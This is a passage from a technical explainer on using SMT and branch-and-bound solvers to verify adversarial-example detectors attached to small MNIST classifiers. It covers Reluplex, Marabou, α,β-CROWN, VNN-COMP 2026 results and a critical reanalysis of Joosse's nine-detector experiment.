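Because of monotonicity, binary search can find the distance to the nearest error. The example has no false negatives at limits up to 0.025 and some at every larger limit. Suppose we know only that this distance is between 0 and 0.1. A query at 0.05 is satisfiable, so the nearest error is at most 0.05 away. A query at 0.025 is unsatisfiable, so the nearest error is more than 0.025 away. Queries at 0.0375 and 0.03125 are satisfiable, which leaves a range from 0.025 to 0.03125 after four queries. Carlini and colleagues started from an adversarial example that an attack had already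 found and searched this way until the range was below 0.001.

In practice, a search can take more queries because some run out of time or memory. Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, searched 200 possible limits for each image on twelve MNIST classifiers. Eight queries are enough if every query gets an answer, but the average was 12.68 and one search took 74. Running two queries at a time reduced the average wait per image from about 9,800 to 6,700 seconds, partly because a proof at the larger limit made the query at the smaller one unnecessary, and an adversarial example at the smaller limit made the query at the larger one unnecessary.

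The results also show that the ranking of two classifiers can change with the distance limit. At 0.012, one classifier had no errors near any of the images tested, while another had errors near 7% of them. At 0.04, the first had errors near 51% of the images and the second near 34%. The ranking of detectors could change in the same way.

Joosse preferred a fixed limit because it needs a fixed number of queries. Eight rounds of binary search could raise the maximum number of queries for false negatives from nine to 72 per image. Binary search also moves toward the hardest queries. In *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried many limits on three small MNIST classifiers, allowing an hour per query. They obtained 285 proofs and 36 counterexamples, but 474 queries timed out, especially near the limit where the answer changes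 from unsatisfiable to satisfiable. They deliberately chose more limits in that area, which somewhat inflates the overall share of timeouts. They also used a general-purpose optimiser without the built-in attacks that help specialised verifiers find counterexamples quickly.

A verifier can reuse some of its work from one query to the next. While solving a query, it may discover that a certain combination of ReLU cases is impossible. Elsaleh and colleagues proved that the combination remains impossible at every smaller limit. They added this reuse to Marabou and ran binary searches around 1,000 MNIST images. The number of completed searches rose from 160 to 185, a useful improvement, but more than 800 remained unfinished.

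### Why 0.002?

Joosse gives two reasons for choosing a limit of 0.002. The solver's running time grew quickly as the limit increased, but at 0.002 every query finished within a minute. And many of the normal images already had a false negative or false positive within that distance, so there was no need to search farther.

The second reason is sound if the aim is to show that detectors fail. Every image with an error within 0.002 also has one within 0.01 or 0.1, so a larger limit could not lower the counts. But it is a poor reason if the aim is to show that a detector works, because a clean result at 0.002 doesn't guarantee one at 0.003, and attacks on MNIST commonly use limits of 0.1 or more.

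The limit is also smaller than the smallest step in an ordinary image file. An 8-bit greyscale image has 256 levels, so neighbouring levels are 1/255, or about 0.0039, apart. If the normal image is an 8-bit file, changing one pixel by a single level exceeds the limit. An attacker who can submit only 8-bit files therefore has no altered image within the limit to use, even if the solver finds a false negative. This restriction does not apply if the attacker can pass decimal values directly to the classifier.

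Joosse's own normal images complicate the comparison because the added noise generally puts their pixels between the 8-bit levels. Rounding a pixel to the nearest level moves it by at most 0.00196, which is just inside the limit, so the box contains at least one 8-bit image (the rounded original). About 2% of the pixels, or roughly 16 per image, have two levels within the limit, which gives tens of thousands of possible 8-bit images. An error on one of these would remain after the image was saved to a file, but the solver searches all real values, and its solution will almost never be one of these 8-bit images.

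To search only 8-bit images, a query would have to require each pixel to be a whole number divided by 255. Linear real arithmetic cannot express this, although the kind of optimiser Tjeng and colleagues used can. The ordinary query is still useful for proofs, because if no real-valued image in the box is an error, no 8-bit image in the box is one either.

An error within 0.002 is still a defect, even if nobody can exploit it through a file. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than the precision of its input, since cameras and file formats discard them. A change this small cannot plausibly turn one digit into another, so the original label is about as reliable as it can be. The errors Joosse's queries find are therefore real errors of the classifier and detector, but they don't show how easily someone could attack the system in practice.

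### Avoiding both kinds of error

What a detector must do to avoid both errors in a box follows from their definitions alone. Let W be the set of inputs in the box that the classifier gets wrong, and F the set of inputs in the box that the detector flags.

- If there are no false negatives, every input in W is also in F.
- If there are no false positives, every input in F is also in W.

Together these mean that F and W are the same set, so the detector must flag exactly the inputs in the box that the classifier gets wrong. If the classifier gets every input in the box right, the detector must flag nothing. If it gets some right and some wrong, the detector's boundary has to follow the classifier's boundary between right and wrong answers.

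In the two-input example, the classifier is wrong when h is above 0.1. The detector's threshold was 0.15, but we can try others:

| Distance limit | Values of h in the box | Threshold 0.08 | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 to 0.07 | No errors | No errors | No errors |
| 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.09 | False positives | No errors | No errors |
| 0.03 | 0 to 0.11 | False positives | No errors | False negatives |
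| 0.06 | 0 to 0.17 | False positives | No errors | False negatives |

With a threshold of 0.08, the detector flags (0.52, 0.43), where h is 0.09 and the classifier is right, so this is a false positive. With a threshold of 0.15, it still passes (0.53, 0.42), which is a false negative. Once the limit exceeds 0.025 and the box contains both inputs the classifier gets right and inputs it gets wrong, only a threshold of exactly 0.1 avoids both errors. Even a threshold of 0.1001 would leave a thin strip of false negatives.

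The distance limit therefore determines what the detector has to do. If the limit is smaller than the distance from a correctly classified image to the nearest input the classifier gets wrong, a detector that never flags anything makes no errors around that image. Above that distance, the detector has to match the classifier's decision boundary exactly within the box being searched. A separately trained detector will almost certainly fail to do this, and any mismatch means the box contains a false negative, a false positive or both.

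For some designs, an exact match is impossible. For example, a detector might read only the classifier's ten scores, and the scores for 3 and 8 might be nearly equal, with 8 slightly ahead. The detector should flag the input if the normal image was a 3, because the classifier is then wrong, and pass it if the normal image was an 8, because the classifier is then right. If the same ten scores occur in both boxes, the detector must make a mistake in one of them. A detector that reads the pixels can avoid this problem because the images differ.

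The requirement also differs from what designers usually train detectors to do. A detector trained on normal and attacked images learns to recognise signs of tampering. But the classifier may still label most altered images in a box correctly, and under these definitions flagging any of those images is a false positive. A perfect tampering detector would therefore have false positives in almost every box.

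A tester can relax the standard by ignoring narrow mistakes. In the example, if a false negative counts only when the wrong class wins by more than 0.05, h must be above 0.15. Any threshold from 0.1 to 0.15 then avoids both errors, though an attacker can still use the narrower mistakes.

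## The solvers and how they search

Apart from the ReLUs, everything in the two queries is linear, and computers solve linear constraints quickly even with thousands of unknowns. The ReLUs make the queries difficult because each one can be inactive (its output is zero) or active (its output equals its input), which gives up to 2ⁿ combinations for n undecided ReLUs. Joosse's classifier and hidden-layer detector have 64 ReLUs between them, so there could be 2⁶⁴ combinations, and checking them all at a million per second would take more than half a million years.

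Solvers therefore try to settle as many ReLUs as possible without splitting into cases. In the two-input example, where h = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), a distance limit of 0.02 keeps x₁ − x₂ between 0.01 and 0.09, so the ReLU is active everywhere in the box and h = x₁ − x₂. With a limit of 0.03, x₁ − x₂ is between −0.01 and 0.11. The ReLU can then be active or inactive, and the solver may have to split the problem in two.

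### Why no known method is always fast

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed solution is easy to check by running the network on it, but finding one can be hard. Every other problem with easily checked solutions can be translated into a question about a ReLU network, including many for which nobody knows a method that is always fast.

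Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of test networks built on such a translation. Each network encodes a logic puzzle, a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C" that must all be true. The network has one input per letter, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A single ReLU can test the example clause:

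ReLU(x_C − x_A − x_B)

This is 1 if C is true and A and B are false, which is the only combination that breaks the clause, and 0 otherwise. Inputs can also take values such as 0.3, so the network needs a second part to reject them. For an input x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes all these quantities zero. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

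NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many individual networks are much easier to verify. The competition used 100 of these puzzle networks, with up to 100 letters each, and four verifiers solved all of them.

### Reluplex

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear constraints. Simplex keeps a current value for every variable and a table of equations, each expressing one "basic" variable in terms of non-basic ones. The values always satisfy the equations, but some may be outside their limits, and simplex corrects these one at a time. It can change a non-basic variable directly, which also changes the basic variables that depend on it. To change a basic variable, it first rearranges the equation so that this variable swaps roles with a non-basic one, a step called a pivot. If a basic variable is outside its limits and no other variable in its equation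 can move in a direction that would bring it closer to them, the constraints have no solution.

Reluplex adds one freedom. It also lets the input and output of a ReLU disagree for a while, and repairs the disagreement later.

The false negative query for the two-input example shows how this works. The distance limit is 0.03, a = x₁ − x₂ and h = ReLU(a). The query requires h to be between 0.101 and 0.15, which avoids a strict inequality. Reluplex usually starts with every variable at zero, but this example starts from the normal input because it is shorter, with x₁ = 0.50, x₂ = 0.45, a = 0.05 and h = 0.05.

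1. h is too low, so the solver raises it to 0.101. Every variable is now within its limits, but the ReLU is violated because ReLU(0.05) is 0.05.
2. The solver can repair the ReLU by lowering h or raising a. Lowering h would undo the previous step, so it raises a to 0.101. Since a is basic, it first rewrites the equation as x₁ = a + x₂. The change moves x₁ to 0.551.
3. x₁ is now above its limit of 0.53. The solver rewrites the equation as x₂ = x₁ − a and lowers x₁ to 0.53, which moves x₂ to 0.429.

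The solver has now satisfied all the constraints without splitting the ReLU into cases, so the query is satisfiable and (0.53, 0.429) is a false negative.

Repairs can also loop. If the solver had lowered h in step 2, it would have returned to its starting point. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits on it after five, a threshold Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. A split creates one subproblem in which the ReLU is inactive and another in which it is active. In the example, the inactive case fails immediately because h would be 0, and simplex can solve the active case on its own. Katz and colleagues proved that, in exact arithmetic, the procedure always finishes with the right answer, but their program uses rounded arithmetic for speed.

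Reluplex also tightens the variables' limits as it runs, which can determine whether a ReLU is active or inactive before any split. It can derive these limits from constraints on the input or the output. In the example, h ≥ 0.101 means that a is also at least 0.101. Since x₂ is at least 0.42, x₁ must be at least 0.521, and since x₁ is at most 0.53, x₂ can be at most 0.429. This shrinks the search region from a square with sides of 0.06 to one with sides of 0.009, where the ReLU must be active. With a distance limit of 0.02, the same reasoning requires x₁ to be at least 0.531, but its upper limit is 0.52, so Reluplex proves the query unsatisfiable without searching.

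A contradiction often depends on only some of the earlier choices. If the solver has made eight splits and the latest one the contradiction depends on is the fifth, it can discard the last three at once without trying their alternatives. This is a simple form of conflict analysis, a standard technique in SMT solvers.

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs, so there could in theory be 2³⁰⁰ combinations of ReLU states. Reluplex proved that all 42 networks tested for one property never report "clear of conflict" in certain situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. This took an average of about 1,240 splits and 11 minutes per network. After Reluplex had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, tighter limits often settled all the others. Some properties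 were much harder to check, and five of the checks ran out of time.

"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" also compares Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries, with a four-hour limit for each. Reluplex solved all eight, taking between 2 and 93 seconds. The SMT solvers Yices and MathSat solved two each, while Z3 and CVC4 solved none. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three in about a second each but timed out whenever it had to split cases. All eight queries were satisfiable, so the comparison doesn't test how well the solvers prove that no solution exists. The SMT solvers also used exact arithmetic, which is usually at least ten times slower than floating-point arithmetic, so their poor results aren't due only to how they handle ReLUs.

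Researchers still build on the method. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) uses it in a framework for verifying convolutional networks.

### Marabou

Marabou, the solver Joosse used, began as a complete rewrite of Reluplex. It kept Reluplex's basic approach and added its own engine for linear constraints, but at first it made little use of the network's layered structure. Wu and colleagues changed a great deal in version 2.0, including the search procedure.

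The new default procedure, DeepSoI, adds up the violations of all the ReLUs and tries to reduce the total. After step 1 of the Reluplex example, h is 0.101 while ReLU(a) is 0.05, so the violation is 0.051. The query is satisfiable if the total can reach zero. Reluplex instead repairs one violated ReLU at a time, which may break others. DeepSoI makes some choices at random, so Marabou can run several copies on the same query with different random numbers. DeepSoI also helps choose where to split by estimating which ReLU affects the total most. Wu and colleagues report that it consistently outperforms Reluplex.

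The other major change is bound propagation, which computes guaranteed limits on each neuron's value, layer by layer. Marabou 2.0 recalculates these limits after every split and passes them to the search. It also handles a split by changing existing limits instead of adding equations, which cut the running time of its simplex engine by more than half.

Marabou 2.0 came second in the 2023 edition of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, and first among the tools that ran without a graphics processor. It isn't among the 13 tools in the 2026 edition, although its team contributed one of the sets of test queries. Work on Marabou continued in 2026, when the experiments on reusing impossible ReLU combinations, described earlier, added a new feature to it.

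### Other ways to search

General SMT solvers can still be useful if another technique reduces the amount of searching they have to do. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2017), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, divided the region around an image into discrete steps and used Z3 in a layer-by-layer search. Such a search covers the whole region only if the steps are small enough that no error lies between them. Reluplex and Marabou treat the region as continuous, so they don't need this assumption.

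Mixed-integer programming gives each undecided ReLU an extra unknown, z, that must be either 0 or 1. If the ReLU's input a lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the constraints are:

- h ≥ 0 and h ≥ a
- h ≤ u × z
- h ≤ a − l × (1 − z)

When z is 1, they force h to equal a. When z is 0, they force h to be 0. The optimiser first solves an easier problem in which z can be any number between 0 and 1, and splits on z only if it has to. The easier problem allows some values of h that the network can't produce:

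a ≤ h ≤ u × (a − l) / (u − l), for a between 0 and u

In the two-input example at a distance limit of 0.03, l is −0.01 and u is 0.11. If a is 0.05, the true h is 0.05 and the easier problem allows values up to 0.055. With loose limits of −10 and 10, it would allow values up to about 5, making it almost useless. This is why Tjeng and colleagues, whose verifier uses this encoding, put so much effort into calculating tight ranges. They reported that their verifier was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex, even though Gurobi had done badly in the earlier comparison. Wu and colleagues found that Gurobi and Marabou's own search tend to do well on different queries, so Marabou 2.0 can pass a whole query to Gurobi.

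NeuralSAT is closer to an ordinary SMT solver. It follows the DPLL(T) architecture, which divides the work between a logic engine and a theory solver. The logic engine chooses cases for the ReLUs, and the theory solver checks whether the choices are consistent with the arithmetic. When the choices are inconsistent, the engine records the reason as a clause. For example, if making neuron 3 active and neuron 7 inactive leads to a contradiction, the clause says that these two choices can't occur together. This clause rules out a quarter of all combinations, and the engine doesn't have to rediscover the contradiction elsewhere in the search. NeuralSAT detects many of these contradictions using bound propagation.

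The most successful approach at present is branch and bound on a graphics processor, and the leading example is α,β-CROWN. It computes bounds on the network's outputs over the whole box. If the bounds rule out an error, the query is unsatisfiable. If not, it splits on an undecided ReLU (or divides the box itself) and computes new bounds for each part. The parts are independent, so a graphics processor can work on many at once.

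Tight limits matter a great deal, and the simplest method gives loose ones because it bounds each neuron separately and ignores how neurons depend on each other. Suppose two neurons both equal x, which lies between 0.48 and 0.52. Their difference is always 0, but their separate ranges imply only that it lies between −0.04 and 0.04. α,β-CROWN instead bounds each value above and below with formulas for straight lines, so the two x's cancel. It adjusts the slopes of these lines to make the limits as tight as it can, and takes the choices made in earlier splits into account.

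Detector queries need extra care because a false negative must meet two conditions at once. With a distance limit of 0.03 and the threshold changed to 0.1, the detector in the two-input example catches every error. A false negative would need both h − 0.1 > 0 and 0.1 − h ≥ 0. Bounding each expression separately can't rule this out, since each is positive somewhere in the box. Dividing the box doesn't help, because some part will always contain inputs on both sides of h = 0.1. But the two expressions always add up to 0, and a false negative would make their sum positive, so a verifier that checks the sum can immediately prove that there are no false negatives. Simplex combines constraints this way automatically because it handles all the linear ones together.

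Not all of these tools are SMT solvers in the strict sense of a logic engine combined with a solver for a particular theory.

| Tool or method | How it handles undecided ReLUs | SMT solver in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Z3, CVC4, Yices, MathSat | Treat each as an ordinary "or" | Yes |
| Reluplex | Repairs violations, splits after five repairs | Yes |
| Marabou 2.0 | Reduces total violation, then splits | Yes, except when Gurobi solves the whole query |
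| NeuralSAT | Splits and learns clauses from conflicts | Yes, by design |
| Tjeng and colleagues' verifier | Adds a 0-or-1 unknown for each | No, mixed-integer programming |
| α,β-CROWN | Splits and recomputes limits on a graphics processor | No, branch and bound |

Despite this distinction, a detector's designer can write the same false negative query for α,β-CROWN as for Marabou, as long as both tools accept the network and the form of the query.

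### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP gives every tool the same queries and a choice of computers with similar rental costs. In 2026 the main track had 3,373 queries in 24 sets. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one, and the organisers scaled the scores so that each set was worth up to 100. Ladner and colleagues report the following results for the six highest-ranked tools.

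| Place | Tool | Score (maximum 2,400) | Queries solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 (94%) |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 (92%) |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 (79%) |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 (78%) |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 (59%) |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 (53%) |

The top eight tools all ran on machines with graphics processors. Vibecheck was a newcomer that its developers built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. It combines several of the methods above, including mixed-integer programming and branch and bound. NeuralSAT was the highest-ranked tool designed as an SMT solver.

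Newer tools outperform Reluplex on the aircraft networks. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 queries about these networks with a time limit of 116 seconds per query, including the five on which Reluplex had run out of time. They also ran on much more powerful hardware, so better algorithms explain only part of the improvement.

The competition now covers fully connected and convolutional networks, networks with max-pooling, sigmoids and trigonometric functions, and small vision transformers. The largest network is VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and biases). α,β-CROWN solved all 18 queries about it, some of which allow changes to only one pixel and others small changes to all 150,528 input values. By comparison, Joosse's classifier and hidden-layer detector together have fewer than 27,000 parameters.

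A network's size alone doesn't reliably predict how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN left 209 queries unsolved, and 77 of these were about vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. Transformers contain softmax and products of unknowns, which don't split into linear cases. The tool ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries. But the query set excludes most images with easily found adversarial examples, so it is unlikely to expose a false proof.

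Most of the other unsolved queries were about image classifiers:

- 40 came from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes.
- 28 came from fully connected networks trained on digits and small photographs, with only about 30 seconds per query.
- 23 came from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of slightly larger photographs.
- 22 came from networks that researchers had trained to be easier to verify.

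The last result is less surprising given how the organisers chose the queries. They included 18 of the 60 in that set because α,β-CROWN had already failed to solve them in 1,000 seconds. About a third of the queries in the set were not solved by any tool.

These results are encouraging for verifying detectors larger than Joosse's, but they are indirect evidence. None of the query sets that Ladner and colleagues describe pairs a classifier with an adversarial example detector. Most of the image queries test only whether the classifier's answer can change. A detector adds more ReLUs and a second condition, and the most interesting boxes are those where the classifier makes mistakes. In such a box, finding one misclassified image settles an ordinary robustness query, but for a detector query the verifier must find one that also passes the detector, or prove that the detector catches them all.

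### One query, two networks

The VNN-LIB 2.0 format suits such questions because a query can declare the classifier and the detector separately and link their values, as in the earlier example. Roy and colleagues designed each declaration to describe only a network's inputs, outputs and any hidden values the query needs. The user supplies the network files when starting the solver. A researcher can therefore compare several detectors that match the same declaration by keeping the query and swapping the detector file, even if the detectors have different weights or numbers of hidden layers.

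The format also lets a query declare that two networks are the same. Some detectors run the classifier twice, once on the original image and once on a smoothed copy, and flag the image if the answers differ. A query about such a detector needs two copies of the classifier. If they are declared identical, the solver can reuse some of what it derives about one copy for the other. A similar declaration covers networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a classifier before and after retraining. Roy and colleagues expect this sharing to make verification much more efficient.

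A query can't directly compare numbers of different types, so it can't directly link a classifier that uses 32-bit numbers to a detector compressed to 16-bit ones. Whoever writes the query would have to convert one of them first, or declare all the values as real numbers and accept that the proof ignores rounding.

Support for VNN-LIB 2.0 is growing but uneven. Every query set in the main track of the 2026 competition came in a VNN-LIB 2.0 version, although some tools fell back on the older format when a query used something they did not support. A smaller extended track had two sets of 50 queries about the aircraft networks, available only in the new format. In one set, called "isomorphic" after the standard's term for networks with the same structure, α,β-CROWN solved all 50 queries, PyRAT 40, Vibecheck 38 and CORA 32. None of the other nine tools solved any. Someone with a detector query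 in the new format therefore has only a few strong tools to choose from.

The alternative is to merge the classifier and detector into one network, which nearly every tool can read. Several competition entries already merge networks this way, including one that joins an image generator to a network that evaluates its images.

Joosse's hidden-layer detector shows what merging involves if the tool accepts only a simple chain of layers:

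1. The first hidden layer contains the classifier's 32 ReLUs, as before.
2. The second contains the detector's 32 ReLUs and 32 more that copy the classifier's hidden values.
3. The output layer computes the ten digit scores from the copies and the two detector scores from the detector's ReLUs.

The copies are necessary because each layer in a chain can take input only from the layer before it. The solver never has to split on them, since the classifier's hidden values are never negative and ReLU leaves such values unchanged. If the network copied the ten digit scores instead, each score would need two ReLUs, ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s), because it can be negative, and the solver might have to split on these. If the tool allows branches, the output layer can take input directly from the classifier's hidden layer and needs no copies.

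Merging the networks simplifies bound propagation. In a query with two separate networks, the detector's inputs have no preset range, so the solver must work one out from the link to the classifier. In a merged network, it can calculate limits from the pixels to the detector's outputs in a single pass. Besides the mismatch with the deployed files, merging carries the risk that someone builds the merged file incorrectly. A simple check is to run the original programs and the merged network on the same images and compare the outputs, which can reveal a wrong connection but doesn't prove that the two versions agree on every input.

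## An experiment on nine detectors of altered digits

Joosse tested whether a solver's results could contradict a detector's usual test scores, using nine detectors attached to one digit classifier. Joosse first scored each detector on a conventional test set of attacked images, then used Marabou to search for false negatives and false positives within 0.002 of normal images. The results of the two evaluations differed sharply. The detector with the highest test accuracy, 99.99%, had a false negative close to each of the 200 normal images examined.

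### The set-up

The digits came from MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Their backgrounds are perfectly black, so a detector could catch most attacks just by checking for nonzero background pixels. That wouldn't work on ordinary photographs, so Joosse prevented it by adding the noise mentioned earlier, up to 0.2 per pixel, to both the training and test images.

The classifier had a single hidden layer of 32 ReLUs. After 20 passes through the training images, it labelled 95.7% of the test images correctly. This is well below the best results on MNIST, but Joosse chose a small network to keep the queries manageable.

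To produce adversarial examples, Joosse ran FGSM with a step of 0.1 per pixel and kept only the images that the classifier got right before the attack and wrong after it. This left 58,408 training images and 9,540 test images. The classifier gets about 9,570 test images right without the attack, so the attack succeeded on nearly all of them. The detectors' data paired each remaining image with its attacked version, giving 116,816 training examples and 19,080 test examples.

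Joosse trained three types of detector on this data:

- the linear support vector machine (SVM) described earlier, a much simplified version of SafetyNet
- a neural network with one hidden layer of ten ReLUs, called "1x10"
- a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs each, called "2x32"

Each type had three copies, with one reading the image, one the classifier's hidden layer and one its scores. The networks are similar to the side-branch detectors of Metzen and colleagues. All of them made ten passes through the training data, because the aim was to compare ways of evaluating detectors, not to build the best one.

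Joosse ran the solver, Marabou, on the same 200 randomly chosen test images for every detector. The nine detectors required up to 18,000 queries in all, and none took longer than a minute. Below, a "close" false negative or false positive is one within 0.002 of a normal image.

### The results

| Detector | Reads | Test accuracy | False negatives (of 9,540) | False positives (of 9,540) | Images with a close false negative (of 200) | Images with a close false positive (of 200) |
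|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | Image | 0.8926 | 1,132 | 917 | 192 | 49 |
| SVM | Hidden layer | 0.6992 | 3,249 | 2,491 | 116 | 95 |
| SVM | Scores | 0.6219 | 3,384 | 3,831 | 175 | 38 |
| 1x10 | Image | 0.9983 | 33 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| 1x10 | Hidden layer | 0.9456 | 614 | 424 | 193 | 16 |
| 1x10 | Scores | 0.8772 | 1,086 | 1,257 | 183 | 34 |
| 2x32 | Image | 0.9999 | 2 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| 2x32 | Hidden layer | 0.9785 | 222 | 189 | 196 | 7 |
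| 2x32 | Scores | 0.9295 | 569 | 776 | 192 | 16 |

On the test set, the larger networks did best, followed by the smaller networks and then the SVMs. Every type did best with the image as input and worst with the scores. The 2x32 detector with the image as input missed two of 9,540 attacked images and raised no false alarms.

The solver's counts of close false negatives nearly reverse this ranking. The two best detectors on the test set have the worst possible count, 200 out of 200. The SVM that reads the hidden layer has by far the lowest count, 116, although its test accuracy is only 70%.

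Joosse measured the disagreement between the two evaluations with Pearson's correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two quantities rise together in a straight line, −1 when one falls in a straight line as the other rises, and near 0 when they have no linear relationship. If both evaluations measured the same kind of quality, detectors with more false negatives on the test set should also have more images with close false negatives, giving a positive correlation. Across the nine detectors, the correlation was −0.804. For false positives it was 0.673, so the two evaluations roughly agreed on those.

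The SVM that reads the scores weakens the agreement on false positives, because it has the most false positives on the test set but fewer close ones than either of the other SVMs. Without it, the correlation would be 0.96. The negative correlation for false negatives doesn't depend on a single detector in this way. It becomes slightly stronger, at −0.93, if we leave out the hidden-layer SVM, whose count of 116 is far from the others.

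### Overfitting to FGSM

Joosse attributes the negative correlation to overfitting. The test set contains only FGSM images, while the solver can return any misclassified image within the limit. On this reading, the more accurate detectors fitted the peculiarities of FGSM so closely that they became worse at recognising other adversarial examples. The larger networks would be affected most because they have more weights with which to overfit. Joosse therefore recommends training on a variety of attacks and keeping the number of weights small, and proposes counting close false negatives to check for overfitting.

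Info Support, the company that hosted the project, repeats this explanation in a plain-language summary and concludes that the detectors are good at catching old attacks but not attacks in general. (The summary's description of its second graph mentions false negatives, but the graph is about false positives.)

The explanation is plausible, since other detectors trained on FGSM have done badly against unfamiliar attacks. But the solver's examples come from a different method than the training examples, and their perturbations are also 50 times smaller. A detector might fail on them for either reason.

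A detector that reads the pixels can spot a large change more easily than a small one. In a normal noisy image, background pixels lie between 0 and 0.2. FGSM raises or lowers each of them by 0.1, which pushes about half of them outside that range, or down to exactly zero if the program clips negative values. With several hundred background pixels per image, this gives the detector plenty of evidence. The added noise stops a detector from relying on pure black, but it doesn't hide a change of 0.1. It would hide a change of 0.002 very well, because only about one background pixel in a hundred would leave the range, and by 0.002 at most.

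This may also explain why Joosse's detectors worked best on the raw image, although Metzen et al. and Lu et al. recommended deeper layers. The hidden layer reduces 784 pixels to 32 numbers, and the output layer reduces those to ten, which discards most of the evidence. It may also matter that the classifier has only one hidden layer while the earlier papers used much deeper networks, which is the reason Joosse suggests.

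The size of a change alone can cause a detector to fail. Metzen and colleagues found that detectors trained on large changes missed smaller ones from the same attack, so overfitting to one attack method cannot explain the result. Detectors trained on small changes did reasonably well on large ones. The largest changes they tested were also only three or four times the smallest, compared with a factor of 50 in Joosse's experiment.

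One of their results, however, shows that training a detector on small changes can fail even when those changes are detectable. On photographs, a detector trained on an iterative attack with small changes did no better than chance, while a detector trained on changes three times as large classified 78% of the images in the small-change test correctly. Retraining Joosse's detectors on changes of 0.002 might fail in the same way.

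Two simple tests could distinguish between the explanations. The first is to run other attacks at a size of 0.1 against Joosse's detectors. If the detectors have overfitted to FGSM, they should miss many of these images. The second is to run FGSM itself at 0.002 and keep the images that fool the classifier. If the detectors miss those too, unfamiliar attack methods aren't needed to explain the failure.

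### A detector that stays silent near clean images

A detector that always answers "normal" would be 50% accurate on Joosse's balanced test set, since it would pass every adversarial image. The solver would find no close false positives, because the detector never flags anything. It would find a close false negative wherever the classifier makes a mistake within the limit. If the classifier makes a mistake near all 200 images, the counts would be 200 false negatives and 0 false positives.

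The 99.99% accurate detector has exactly these counts, so the solver's two numbers can be the same for a detector that catches almost every FGSM image and for one that is switched off. If the solver's examples are real, the accurate detector gives no reliable protection within 0.002 of these images. The counts are little evidence of how it behaves at larger distances, where its training data lay.

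This suggests a simpler reason for the reversed ranking. An accurate detector passes most clean images. A change of 0.002 barely affects its output, so it usually passes everything else in the box too, including any input that the classifier gets wrong. An inaccurate detector flags many clean images by mistake and tends to flag everything around them as well, so any classifier errors there count as detected.

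The hidden-layer SVM flags 26% of the unaltered test images, so it should flag about 52 of the 200 images before the solver changes anything. The table compares rough estimates like this one with the solver's counts.

| Detector | Reads | Unaltered images flagged (expected) | Images with a close false positive | Unaltered images passed (expected) | Images with a close false negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
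| SVM | Image | 19 | 49 | 181 | 192 |
| SVM | Hidden layer | 52 | 95 | 148 | 116 |
| SVM | Scores | 80 | 38 | 120 | 175 |
| 1x10 | Image | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 1x10 | Hidden layer | 9 | 16 | 191 | 193 |
| 1x10 | Scores | 26 | 34 | 174 | 183 |
| 2x32 | Image | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 2x32 | Hidden layer | 4 | 7 | 196 | 196 |
| 2x32 | Scores | 16 | 16 | 184 | 192 |

For all six neural networks, the number of close false negatives is within nine of the number of unaltered images that the detector should pass, so these counts add little to what the ordinary false positive rate predicts. The hidden-layer SVM, by contrast, should pass about 148 unaltered images but has close false negatives for only 116. For about 30 images, then, it seems to pass the unaltered image and flag every error nearby, as a detector should. It also has close false positives for 95 images, so it achieves this partly by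 flagging many inputs that the classifier gets right.

The two solver counts are also negatively correlated across the nine detectors, at −0.91, or −0.73 without the hidden-layer SVM. As explained earlier, a box that contains both right and wrong answers will produce at least one kind of detector error unless the detector follows the classifier's boundary exactly. If all 200 boxes are like this, nearly every image should appear in at least one of the two counts, so the counts should add up to about 200 or more. The totals for the nine detectors range from 200 to 241.

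Joosse's two main correlations are therefore not independent findings. Across the nine detectors, false negatives and false positives on the test set rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.97. Detectors that flag more clean images also have more close false positives, partly because those clean images are themselves close false positives. Close false negatives fall as close false positives rise, so a negative correlation between false negatives on the test set and close false negatives almost has to follow.

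The same mechanism explains a pattern that puzzled Joosse. Every detector had more images with close false negatives than with close false positives, although not every detector had more false negatives than false positives on the test set. All nine detectors pass most clean images, so near a clean image they are more likely to miss an error than to flag a correct answer.

None of this rules out overfitting. The detectors with more weights tend to have more close false negatives, as they should if Joosse's explanation is right. But they are also more accurate, and nine detectors are too few to separate the effect of having more weights from the effect of accuracy. The nine results also aren't independent, because all the detectors share one classifier, one attack and the same 200 images, so anything unusual about that classifier would affect every result in the same way.

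### How many images have any error nearby?

Joosse's table lacks a baseline, the number of images that have any misclassified input within 0.002, whether or not the detector flags it. The count of close false negatives can't exceed this baseline. If only ten of the 200 images had such an input, a count of ten would mean that the detector missed an error near every one of them.

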